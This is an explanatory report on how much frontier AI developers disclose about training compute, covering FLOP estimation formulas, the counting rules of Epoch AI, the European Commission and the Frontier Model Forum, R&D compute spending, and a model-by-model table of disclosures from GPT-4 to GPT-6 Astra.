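# Public disclosure of frontier AI training compute, and how far outsiders can check it

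## What a training compute total is and why outsiders want it

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to train an artificial intelligence model. Developers of large models once published the figure, or enough detail to work it out. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing it, most frontier companies have kept theirs private, and the public relies on estimates by people without access to their records.

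Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a large model takes so many that researchers write totals in powers of ten, so 1e25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second, and it measures how fast a chip works rather than the total number of operations.

People mostly use training compute totals to judge how capable a model is likely to be, but the totals might also help check a developer's claim that it has held back by training less, or later, than it could have. Competitors would want to know whether such a claim is true before slowing down themselves. Whether a published total could show this depends largely on how accurate it is and who has checked it.

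### Parameters, tokens and the final training run

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set during training. The developer collects text and splits it into tokens, each about a word or part of one. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the token that actually came next. In the backward pass, the software works back from the error to calculate how to adjust each parameter to make the error smaller. It then changes the parameters slightly in that direction. A large model goes through both passes for trillions of tokens.

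The final training run is the run, or series of runs, that produces the released model. Developers do a good deal of computing before it, on small trial models and on ideas that fail. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, defines training compute in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* as the FLOP required to train the final version of a system, which excludes that earlier work. Other definitions include different parts of the work, so two honest developers can report different totals for the same work.

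### Counting the operations

For most language models a short formula gives a good approximation:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the chip adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about 6, because the software has to calculate both how the error depends on each layer's parameters, in order to adjust them, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, in order to pass the correction back to the layer before.

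*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on foundation models of the Earth, writes the count out for a single layer. The layer turns an input *x* into an output *y* = *xW*ᵀ, where the matrix *W* holds *n* parameters and *L* is the error:

- the forward pass, *xW*ᵀ, takes 2*n* operations;
- the gradient for the inputs, (∂*L*/∂*y*)*W*, takes another 2*n*;
- the gradient for the parameters, (∂*L*/∂*y*)ᵀ*x*, takes another 2*n*.

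The sum is 6*n* for each token. The European Commission (2025) works several examples in its guidelines for companies that have to estimate their own totals. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × 3.8e9 × 3.3e12 ≈ 7.5e22 FLOP

"Tokens" here means tokens processed, which can be far more than the developer collected. Another of the Commission's models was trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so it processed about 10 trillion tokens. Using the dataset's size in the formula would give a compute total 164 times too small.

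The formula counts only the parameters that are active for each token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which consist partly of separate blocks, and only a few of these blocks run for any one token. The idle blocks use no compute on that token. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion at a time therefore needs about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion.

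The formula also omits some of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a passage. The omitted part grows with the length of the passage. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, its ratio to the counted part is the passage length divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values the model uses to represent each token). For a model 8,000 values wide, the omitted part is about 1% of the counted part at 1,024 tokens, the passage length they used, and would equal the counted part at 96,000 tokens. The formula works well for most training on shorter passages, so a developer that publishes its parameter and token counts has in effect published its total.

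### Counting the hardware

The other way to reach a total ignores the model and looks at the machines:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's methods page, *Estimation*, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a wider range of 20 to 60%.

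Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI said that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day or of 250 chips for ten. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

2,500 × 125e12 × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1e21 FLOP

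Two of the inputs are assumptions. OpenAI did not state the utilisation, so Epoch AI assumed 30%; at 50%, the total would be 1.35e22. OpenAI also did not say which number format it used, and chips run faster on shorter formats. A wrong guess about the format can distort the total more than a wrong guess about utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that the unreported format could change the total by a factor of 4 for MedBERT, which was trained for a week on one V100 chip.

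For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details. Erben and colleagues point out that counting hardware has the advantage of capturing everything the chips did, however unusual the training method. This also makes it hard to tell afterwards which part of the work the computing went to. Because the two methods start from different facts, a developer that publishes the inputs to both lets outsiders compare the results.

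### Epoch AI's database and its confidence grades

Most public discussion of training compute draws on a single source, Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a free database of more than 3,500 machine learning models from 1950 to the present. Its staff take a model's training compute from the developer's publication where they can and otherwise try to estimate it, with notes on their method. Often they can do neither. Epoch AI's *Records*, which documents the database field by field, lists a training compute value for 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38%.

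Each entry has one of three grades. Each grade means Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true value is within a certain factor of the listed value, above or below.

| Grade | Margin either way | What an entry of 1e25 FLOP would mean | Typical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3e24 to 3e25 | The developer states the total, or everything needed to calculate it except utilisation |
| Likely | 10 times | 1e24 to 1e26 | A further detail is missing, such as the number format |
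| Speculative | 31 times | 3e23 to 3e26 | Hardware and training time are themselves guesses or secondhand reports |

These margins are wide. Even for a Confident entry, the top of the range is nine times the bottom. But the grade describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its grade suggests. An entry whose values all come directly from the developer is also graded Confident, on the grounds that there is little room for error. That is reasonable for a database, but the grade then depends on the developer telling the truth.

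### How large the totals are

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. Epoch AI estimates that training the model in that paper took about 7e18 FLOP. The usual outside estimate for GPT-4 is about 2e25 FLOP, nearly three million times as much. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip of the mid-2020s, has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 would need about 1,600 years to train GPT-4.

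The GPT-4 figure is one of the less reliable ones. Epoch AI grades it Speculative because it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, that grade means the true total could be anywhere from about 6e23 to 6e26 FLOP.

That range includes both thresholds that governments have chosen, 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. The developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. The Biden administration used 1e26 in the AI Diffusion Framework, one of its final acts, to identify the models on which it wanted to place requirements.

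Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reported that, by Epoch AI's estimates, about 30 publicly available models had passed 1e25 FLOP by April 2025 and 2 had passed 1e26. The first in the data to pass 1e26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that around 30 models would pass 1e26 by the start of 2027 if trends continued.

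### Why researchers, regulators and rivals want the figure

Researchers want training compute totals because compute helps predict a model's performance. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error at predicting text falls smoothly as training compute rises, across several orders of magnitude. Researchers outside the company also need the totals to tell how much of a new model's improvement over an old one came from using more compute and how much came from using it more efficiently.

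Regulators want a number they can get before a model is released. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls cumulative training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Erben and colleagues add that a developer can calculate it before training starts, and that it rises with cost, so a threshold mainly affects well-funded companies. They acknowledge that better methods steadily lower the compute needed for a given level of ability, and that a training total excludes the extra computing some newer systems do to improve their answers. They still consider it the best measure available before release, but they would raise the EU's threshold from 1e25 to 1e26 because they think the lower figure covers too many models.

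Rivals want to know a competitor's total because it indicates how much it would cost to match the competitor's model. A series of totals over several years would indicate whether the competitor is speeding up or slowing down, which would help someone decide whether to believe a claim of restraint. Training compute for leading models has risen about four- to fivefold a year, so even a total that stayed level would be a marked change.

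### Reported, estimated and verified figures

How far a total can be trusted depends on where it comes from. A self-reported figure comes from the developer, which has the training records and so can be very precise, but outsiders have to trust the developer. An outside estimate is made without those records, using the formulas above or some cruder method. It may be off by a factor of 3 or 30, although the person making it usually has no stake in the answer. A verified figure is one that an independent party has checked against evidence the developer does not control, or against records the developer has opened to inspection.

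To verify compute totals, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to report totals by both formulas and compare the results. They also suggest that cloud companies, which can see how heavily a customer uses their chips, could confirm the scale of a run. They doubt that thorough verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements. The EU's rules do not yet provide it. Developers estimate their own totals, which the European Commission expects to be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement, and notify the Commission if a model crosses the threshold. The Commission undertakes to protect trade secrets in the information it collects while supervising developers, so a reported total need not reach competitors.

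The source of a compute figure matters more when a developer claims to be showing restraint than it does in ordinary research, because a developer that wants its rivals to slow down has a reason to understate its own training. Its rivals know this. They could use an outside estimate instead, but one that can be off by a factor of 3 in either direction is too imprecise to distinguish a company that used half of its available compute from one that used all of it.

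## What counts towards the total

Developers follow no common rule about which work to include in a compute total, so the total for one model can be several times the total for an identical model.

Epoch AI has counting rules for its database. The European Union's rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind developers but set out how the Commission will enforce the law. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives an industry view in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The table shows which work each of the three would include in the total.

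| Work | Epoch AI | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Yes | Yes | No separate rule |
| Synthetic data written by another model | No | Yes, unless the data is public | No rule |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Apparently not | No | No rule |
| Training a reused base model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer trains the combined model further |
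| Abandoned runs and experiments | No | No | No |
| Low-precision operations | Same as any other | Same as any other | Same as any other |

For general-purpose models outside its systemic-risk class, the Commission uses a second, narrower total that counts only the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. The table describes the cumulative total, which the Commission compares with the threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

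### Post-training

Post-training is the training that follows pre-training, the first long pass over a large body of data. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI adds post-training compute to pre-training compute without weighting either, and has a separate column for fine-tuning compute. The Commission counts post-training because it changes the parameters. The Forum has no specific rule, but it notes that developers often make several post-trained versions of one base model. If more than one version passes a threshold, the Forum would have developers report only the best in a fixed period, such as six months, so the extra training that went into the others would not appear in any total.

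The formula based on parameters and tokens is also easy to misapply to reinforcement learning. Generating attempts takes only forward passes, at about 2 operations per parameter for each token, compared with about 6 for training, and the developer may discard many of the attempts. Suppose a model generates eight attempts of equal length at each problem and is trained on two of them. Generating the attempts takes 8 × 2 = 16 units of compute and training takes 2 × 6 = 12, so a developer that counted only the tokens used in training would miss more than half the compute.

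The grader can also use a lot of compute. Developers often train a separate reward model to score the attempts, and the European Commission does not count that training. Epoch AI objects to such omissions in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 essay published with writers from Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter. A developer might generate millions of responses to train a reward model. OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

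### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. The Commission counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for text the developer discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Epoch AI leaves this compute out, as did the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

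The Commission exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. Under that wording, a company could lower its total by publishing its synthetic dataset, without changing the model. Companies that use another firm's model to write the data, or buy the data ready-made, may not know how much text the supplier discarded. The Commission's AI Office acknowledged this problem in an earlier draft of the rules, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope* (2025), and proposed to accept reasonable estimates.

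Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Some newer uses of models are harder to classify. Kimi K2's developers had models generate whole practice environments for post-training, with tools, tasks and grading criteria, and it is not obvious how much of that work a rule about synthetic "data" would cover.

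In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate the scores that a larger teacher gives to each possible next token. This uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce the scores, and train the student. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. It does not mention the compute used to run the teacher, but its general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so running the teacher probably counts.

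Leaving out the teacher's training compute can make it seem that a capable model took very little compute to produce. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta used distillation from a much larger model, Behemoth, to train the small and medium versions of Llama 4. A developer can use one teacher to train many students, and there is no obvious way to divide the teacher's compute among them.

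### Reused models and abandoned runs

Developers often start from a model they already have, and the rules largely agree that the earlier training counts. Epoch AI includes the training of any pretrained base model that a developer used as a component, and the Commission includes the training behind any weights that a developer merged or started from. The Forum treats separately trained models as one model if the developer combines them and trains the result further. It would not add together the compute for a chat model and a safety filter that were never trained together.

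Including the base model's training compute in a model's total is sensible for judging that one model, but it makes totals misleading to add up. If a company releases five models built on the same base, adding their totals counts the base's compute five times.

None of the rules includes experiments or failed runs. The Forum excludes discarded branches because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. The AI Office's draft excluded research, small test runs and similar work if they came before the main pre-training run. The final guidelines replace this timing test and exclude compute that improved the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", as when researchers find a better training method by trying several on small models.

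A developer that calculates training compute by adding up the hours its chips worked will include failed stretches of a run unless it subtracts them.

### What counts as one operation

All three organisations count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although chips run faster on shorter number formats. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations, but accepts that the work behind each operation may differ. Because both formats count equally, a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can report a larger total from the same chips and weeks of training.

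Totals also differ because sources count operations differently. Epoch AI counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, but some sources count the pair as one, which halves the total. Another difference is whether repeated work counts. Developers save memory by deleting intermediate results and calculating them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work by a third, from 6 operations per parameter for each token to 8. The Forum and the Commission both exclude this repeated work because it doesn't improve the model's abilities.

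### One model with three totals

Suppose a company releases a model with 100 billion active parameters, built from a base model of the same size that it had earlier trained on 12 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens were synthetic. A larger model, with 400 billion active parameters, had generated 3 trillion tokens, and the company kept the best third and did not publish them. The company then trained the base model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model generated 6 trillion tokens of attempts and trained on 2 trillion of them.

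- Training the base model: 6 × 100e9 × 12e12 = 7.2e24 FLOP
- Reinforcement learning: (2 × 100e9 × 6e12) + (6 × 100e9 × 2e12) = 2.4e24 FLOP
- Writing the synthetic data: 2 × 400e9 × 3e12 = 2.4e24 FLOP

| Rule | Work included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| New training only | Reinforcement learning | 2.4e24 FLOP |
| Epoch AI | Reinforcement learning and the base model | 9.6e24 FLOP |
| European Commission | Reinforcement learning, the base model and synthetic data | 1.2e25 FLOP |

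The highest total is five times the lowest. The model is below the EU's threshold under Epoch AI's rule but above it under the Commission's. A company reporting the training compute of its latest release could honestly give the lowest figure if it said it had started from an existing model. None of the totals includes training the larger model that wrote the synthetic data. If that model trained on 15 trillion tokens, training it took another 3.6e25 FLOP, three times the highest figure in the table.

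These gaps are much larger than the Commission's 30% margin of error. The Forum accepts a margin of only 5% for approximations, as the AI Office's draft did.

### Why the total has become a weaker guide to ability

The choice of rule mattered less when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI's essay. Developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text, and both raise pre-training compute. Totals with and without post-training were therefore almost the same, and either was a fair guide to a model's capabilities.

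Reinforcement learning for reasoning changed this. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training, so pre-training made up about 83% of the two combined. Over 8,000 steps of this training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%, far more than one would expect from a 20% increase in pre-training.

The essay's main example is OpenAI's o1, which scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. The essay estimates that the added training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The gain is harder to attribute to added training than R1-Zero's. The essay notes that OpenAI may not have built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also used more computing on each answer, which no training total includes.

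Compute for reasoning training was then growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. The essay suggested that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. Growth that fast cannot last, because once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. But even a temporary burst changes what a total means, because two models with the same total can now differ widely in ability, depending on how their developers divided the compute between pre-training and post-training.

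The essay still defends training compute as a way to identify models that deserve closer examination, partly because auditors can check it after training. It also describes the measure as comparable across organisations, which is harder to accept because the essay itself shows that the usual totals leave out many kinds of work.

### The final run and the cost of getting there

Even the broadest of these rules would leave out most of what developers spend on computing for research and development. R&D compute includes the experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models that come before a final training run, and companies rarely disclose it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that training compute is among the subjects on which AI companies are most opaque.

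Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose more when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings gave their spending on R&D compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those figures with the estimated cost of the final runs behind the companies' released models, and included an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

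| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The filings did not say what the final runs cost, so Denain and Wu worked it out from the training compute of each model. Because companies pay for a model's development some months before releasing it, they matched each spending period with models released one quarter later. They then converted FLOP into dollars:

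**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

Denain and Wu assumed that the companies used Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, at a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They assumed utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 1e24 FLOP would cost about $2.2 million. Across the assumed ranges, the cost would be between about $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how much this uncertainty affected the shares.

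The estimated shares of R&D spending that went to final training runs are quite uncertain, especially MiniMax's. Much of MiniMax's share comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu could only narrow its training cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because they removed the cost of training those models but could not remove the cost of the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers fees to outside computing suppliers but not the hardware it owns. For OpenAI, both the R&D spending and the cost of the final runs are estimates.

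The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when researchers are fixing faults or waiting between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run. Final runs therefore probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally less on experiments, because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. The evidence is stronger for the broader finding that all three companies, though very different in size and based in two countries, appear to have spent less than half of their R&D compute budgets on final runs.

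A developer's published totals can fall even if it hasn't slowed down, because they can leave out experiments and unreleased models. OpenAI's estimated 2024 budget included about $500 million for final training runs. If a company with that budget moved half of the $500 million into experiments, its published totals would fall by about half while its R&D spending stayed the same. It could also train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one. The smaller model's published total could be accurate yet omit the larger model's training, even if that was the company's biggest expense that year.

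## What developers have disclosed and withheld since GPT-4

Since 2023, developers have published everything from an exact training compute total to no figure at all. Their statements fall into five kinds, listed here roughly from most to least useful to an outsider:

- a full total in FLOP;
- the ingredients of a total, such as parameters and tokens, or chips and hours;
- a bound, such as "below 1e26 FLOP";
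- a ratio to another model, such as "ten times the compute of the last version";
- silence.

### Practice before 2023

OpenAI published GPT-3's total training compute in 2020. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper introducing the model, reported that the largest version had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. An appendix listed its training compute as 3.14e23 FLOP, along with totals for seven smaller versions. Readers could check the figure from the parameter and token counts: 6 × 175e9 × 300e9 ≈ 3.15e23.

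Google was equally open about PaLM, its largest language model of 2022. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.5e24 FLOP. Google also disclosed that it used 6,144 of its own TPU v4 chips, running at 46% utilisation.

Neither company gave these models away. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and kept its weights (the values of its parameters) private, so a developer could evidently publish a model's total training compute and still run a business on it.

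### OpenAI's refusal in the GPT-4 report

OpenAI ended this practice in March 2023 with the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The report confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict the next token, using public and licensed data, and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It gave no further details about the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, so outsiders lack the inputs to both formulas for calculating total training compute.

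OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons for withholding details, but did not explain how either applied to training compute in particular. It said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties, which it would select itself, and who could advise it on how to weigh those two concerns against the scientific value of openness.

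Other leading developers also stopped publishing their training compute. When Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere, using data from January 2025, it had no compute figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best-known models of the time. It inferred the training compute of these and nine other models from their test scores, and kept the results out of its main database because they were more speculative than most of its estimates.

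### Developers that kept publishing

Inflection AI announced in November 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using a total of about 1e25 FLOP. It did not disclose the model's parameter count or number of training tokens, so outsiders could not check the total by counting operations.

Meta disclosed much more about Llama 3.1 in July 2024. For the largest version, it reported 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens, 30.84 million H100-hours and a total of 3.8e25 FLOP. Few developers have published so much about a model of that size, and outsiders can use the other figures to check the FLOP total.

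For Llama 4, in April 2025, Meta published ingredients but no total. The medium version, Maverick, had 17 billion active parameters and processed about 22 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 17e9 × 22e12 ≈ 2.2e24 FLOP

Maverick's training compute was about a seventeenth of the total for Llama 3.1, released nine months earlier. But Meta had not cut back its training, as it was still training Maverick's teacher model, Behemoth, which had 288 billion active parameters and so needed 17 times as much compute per token as Maverick.

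Chinese developers have published the figures needed to calculate training compute more often than most American ones. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that DeepSeek-V3 had 37 billion active parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The first two figures give a total of about 3.3e24 FLOP. Alibaba reported 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens for the largest Qwen3 model in April 2025, and Moonshot AI reported 32 billion and 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 that July. Neither company gave chip-hours, so outsiders can calculate a total for these models but have no second figure to compare it with.

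All these Chinese models, like the Llama models, have open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and count them. Their developers could not have kept the parameter counts secret, but they chose to disclose the number of tokens or chip-hours. Mistral, a French company, released Mistral Large 3 with open weights in December 2025. It disclosed the parameter count (41 billion active out of 675 billion) and the number of chips (3,000 Nvidia H200s), but not the number of tokens or the training time, so neither formula gives a total.

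OpenAI has also published figures that outsiders can use to estimate an open-weight model's training compute. In August 2025, it reported that gpt-oss-120b had about 5 billion active parameters and took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. That same week, it released its flagship model, GPT-5, but kept the weights private and gave no comparable figures, so it evidently decides what to disclose model by model.

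Wan and colleagues noted that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed training compute of 6.00e23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. They cited this as an example of a company withholding a kind of information it had previously made public.

### Bounds and ratios

Google began comparing its models with earlier ones in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release. It wrote that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than PaLM but used more training compute. Because PaLM's total was public, readers could infer that PaLM 2 used more than about 2.5e24 FLOP. Google gave no upper limit, so PaLM 2 could have used slightly more compute than PaLM or ten times as much.

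Google's next comparison was vaguer. *Gemini*, the December 2023 paper that introduced the Gemini models, says Google trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, on "a large fleet" of TPU v4 chips in several data centres, and calls this "a significant increase in scale" over PaLM 2. Google had not published total training compute for either model. "Scale" could also have referred to the number of chips, which would indicate how fast Google could train the model but not how long the training lasted.

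When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, it said that it had trained the model with ten times the compute of previous state-of-the-art models. It did not name those models, and the developers of the leading ones had mostly kept their totals private, so outsiders who use this ratio to estimate Grok 3's compute must first estimate an earlier model's. If that first estimate could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, so could the one for Grok 3, even if "ten times" were exact. The figure was probably rounded, since companies tend to use round numbers in announcements.

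A developer can publish a ratio to show whether its training compute is rising or falling without revealing the total. But readers need to know that both figures in the ratio follow the same counting rule.

Anthropic took the unusual step of giving an upper bound on training compute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released the same month as Grok 3. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic had told him the model would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The cost may narrow the range more than the bound does. At Denain and Wu's central assumptions, under which 1e24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million, $30 million would buy about 1.4e25 FLOP. But Anthropic gave this information to one writer and did not specify what the cost included.

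Most of the other partial disclosures are lower bounds, such as more compute than PaLM or a larger run than any before it. Companies like to announce large runs. Someone checking a claim that a company limited its training compute needs an upper bound, because "more than" some amount could mean any larger amount.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. It described the model in several documents, but none gives a compute or parameter figure in its account of the training. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "diverse datasets", filtering and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has dozens of test scores and a price list, but no training figures.

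OpenAI told reporters that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeated the number in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. When asked about the model's size and architecture, he replied that "we're not talking about the internal details". He also said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment, but did not say what share.

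The hardware formula also needs peak speed, utilisation and training time. Outsiders can look up peak speed once they know the chip model, and they can assume a utilisation rate, but OpenAI has not said how long it trained Astra or whether it used all the chips for the model throughout.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, revealed the chip model when he wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". In the text of *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026), PC Gamer interpreted this as a number of server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million. OpenAI's own figure shows that Huang meant GPUs, but without it a reader could have overestimated the number of GPUs by a factor of 72.

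The most detailed document is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires it to publish. The summary follows a standard template that covers training data and has no field for parameters or compute. For the amount of text, OpenAI had to choose one of three ranges (less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion), and it chose the highest.

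That range is too broad to be much use for estimating compute. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, would also fall in it, although training Llama 3.1 took more than 11 times as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3. The range also describes the size of the dataset, not the number of tokens processed.

OpenAI states in the summary that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so no earlier base model's training compute should need to be added to Astra's total. It also states that it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and some specialised models to generate synthetic data. The European Commission would count the compute used to generate that data unless the data is public, but OpenAI does not say how much data it generated.

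### Anthropic and Google in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic describes the training of its recent models without giving quantities. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model from June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it trained them on "a proprietary mix" of public internet data, other datasets and synthetic data. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released that September, it mentions "large, diverse datasets".

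Google publishes a short document called a model card with each Gemini model. The cards have a section on hardware. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from August 2025, this section names the company's TPUs and explains in general terms why they suit large models. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) again named TPUs as the hardware for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots. TPUs are Google's own chips, so readers learn little from this that they would not have guessed. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company promised more essential information than in earlier cards, and mentioned the training dataset, distribution and intended uses, but not compute.

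Both companies also fill in the EU's template on training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) dates from July 2026. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) dates from the same month and covers the Gemma 4 family of open models. Readers can therefore compare the three companies' data by range, but not their compute.

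### The record by model

The table lists what each developer disclosed about selected models. "By formula" marks a compute total that the developer did not highlight but anyone can calculate from its parameter and token counts.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Chip-hours | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | May 2023 | No | No | No | Only "more than PaLM" |
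| Inflection-2 (Inflection AI) | November 2023 | No | No | Chips only | About 1e25 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.8e25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.3e24 by formula |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | No | No | No | Only a ratio |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | No | No | No | Below 1e26, secondhand |
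| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.2e24 by formula |
| Qwen3, largest version (Alibaba) | April 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | 4.8e24 by formula |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | 3.0e24 by formula |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | December 2025 | Yes | No | Chips only | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | No | Over 10 trillion | Chips only | No |

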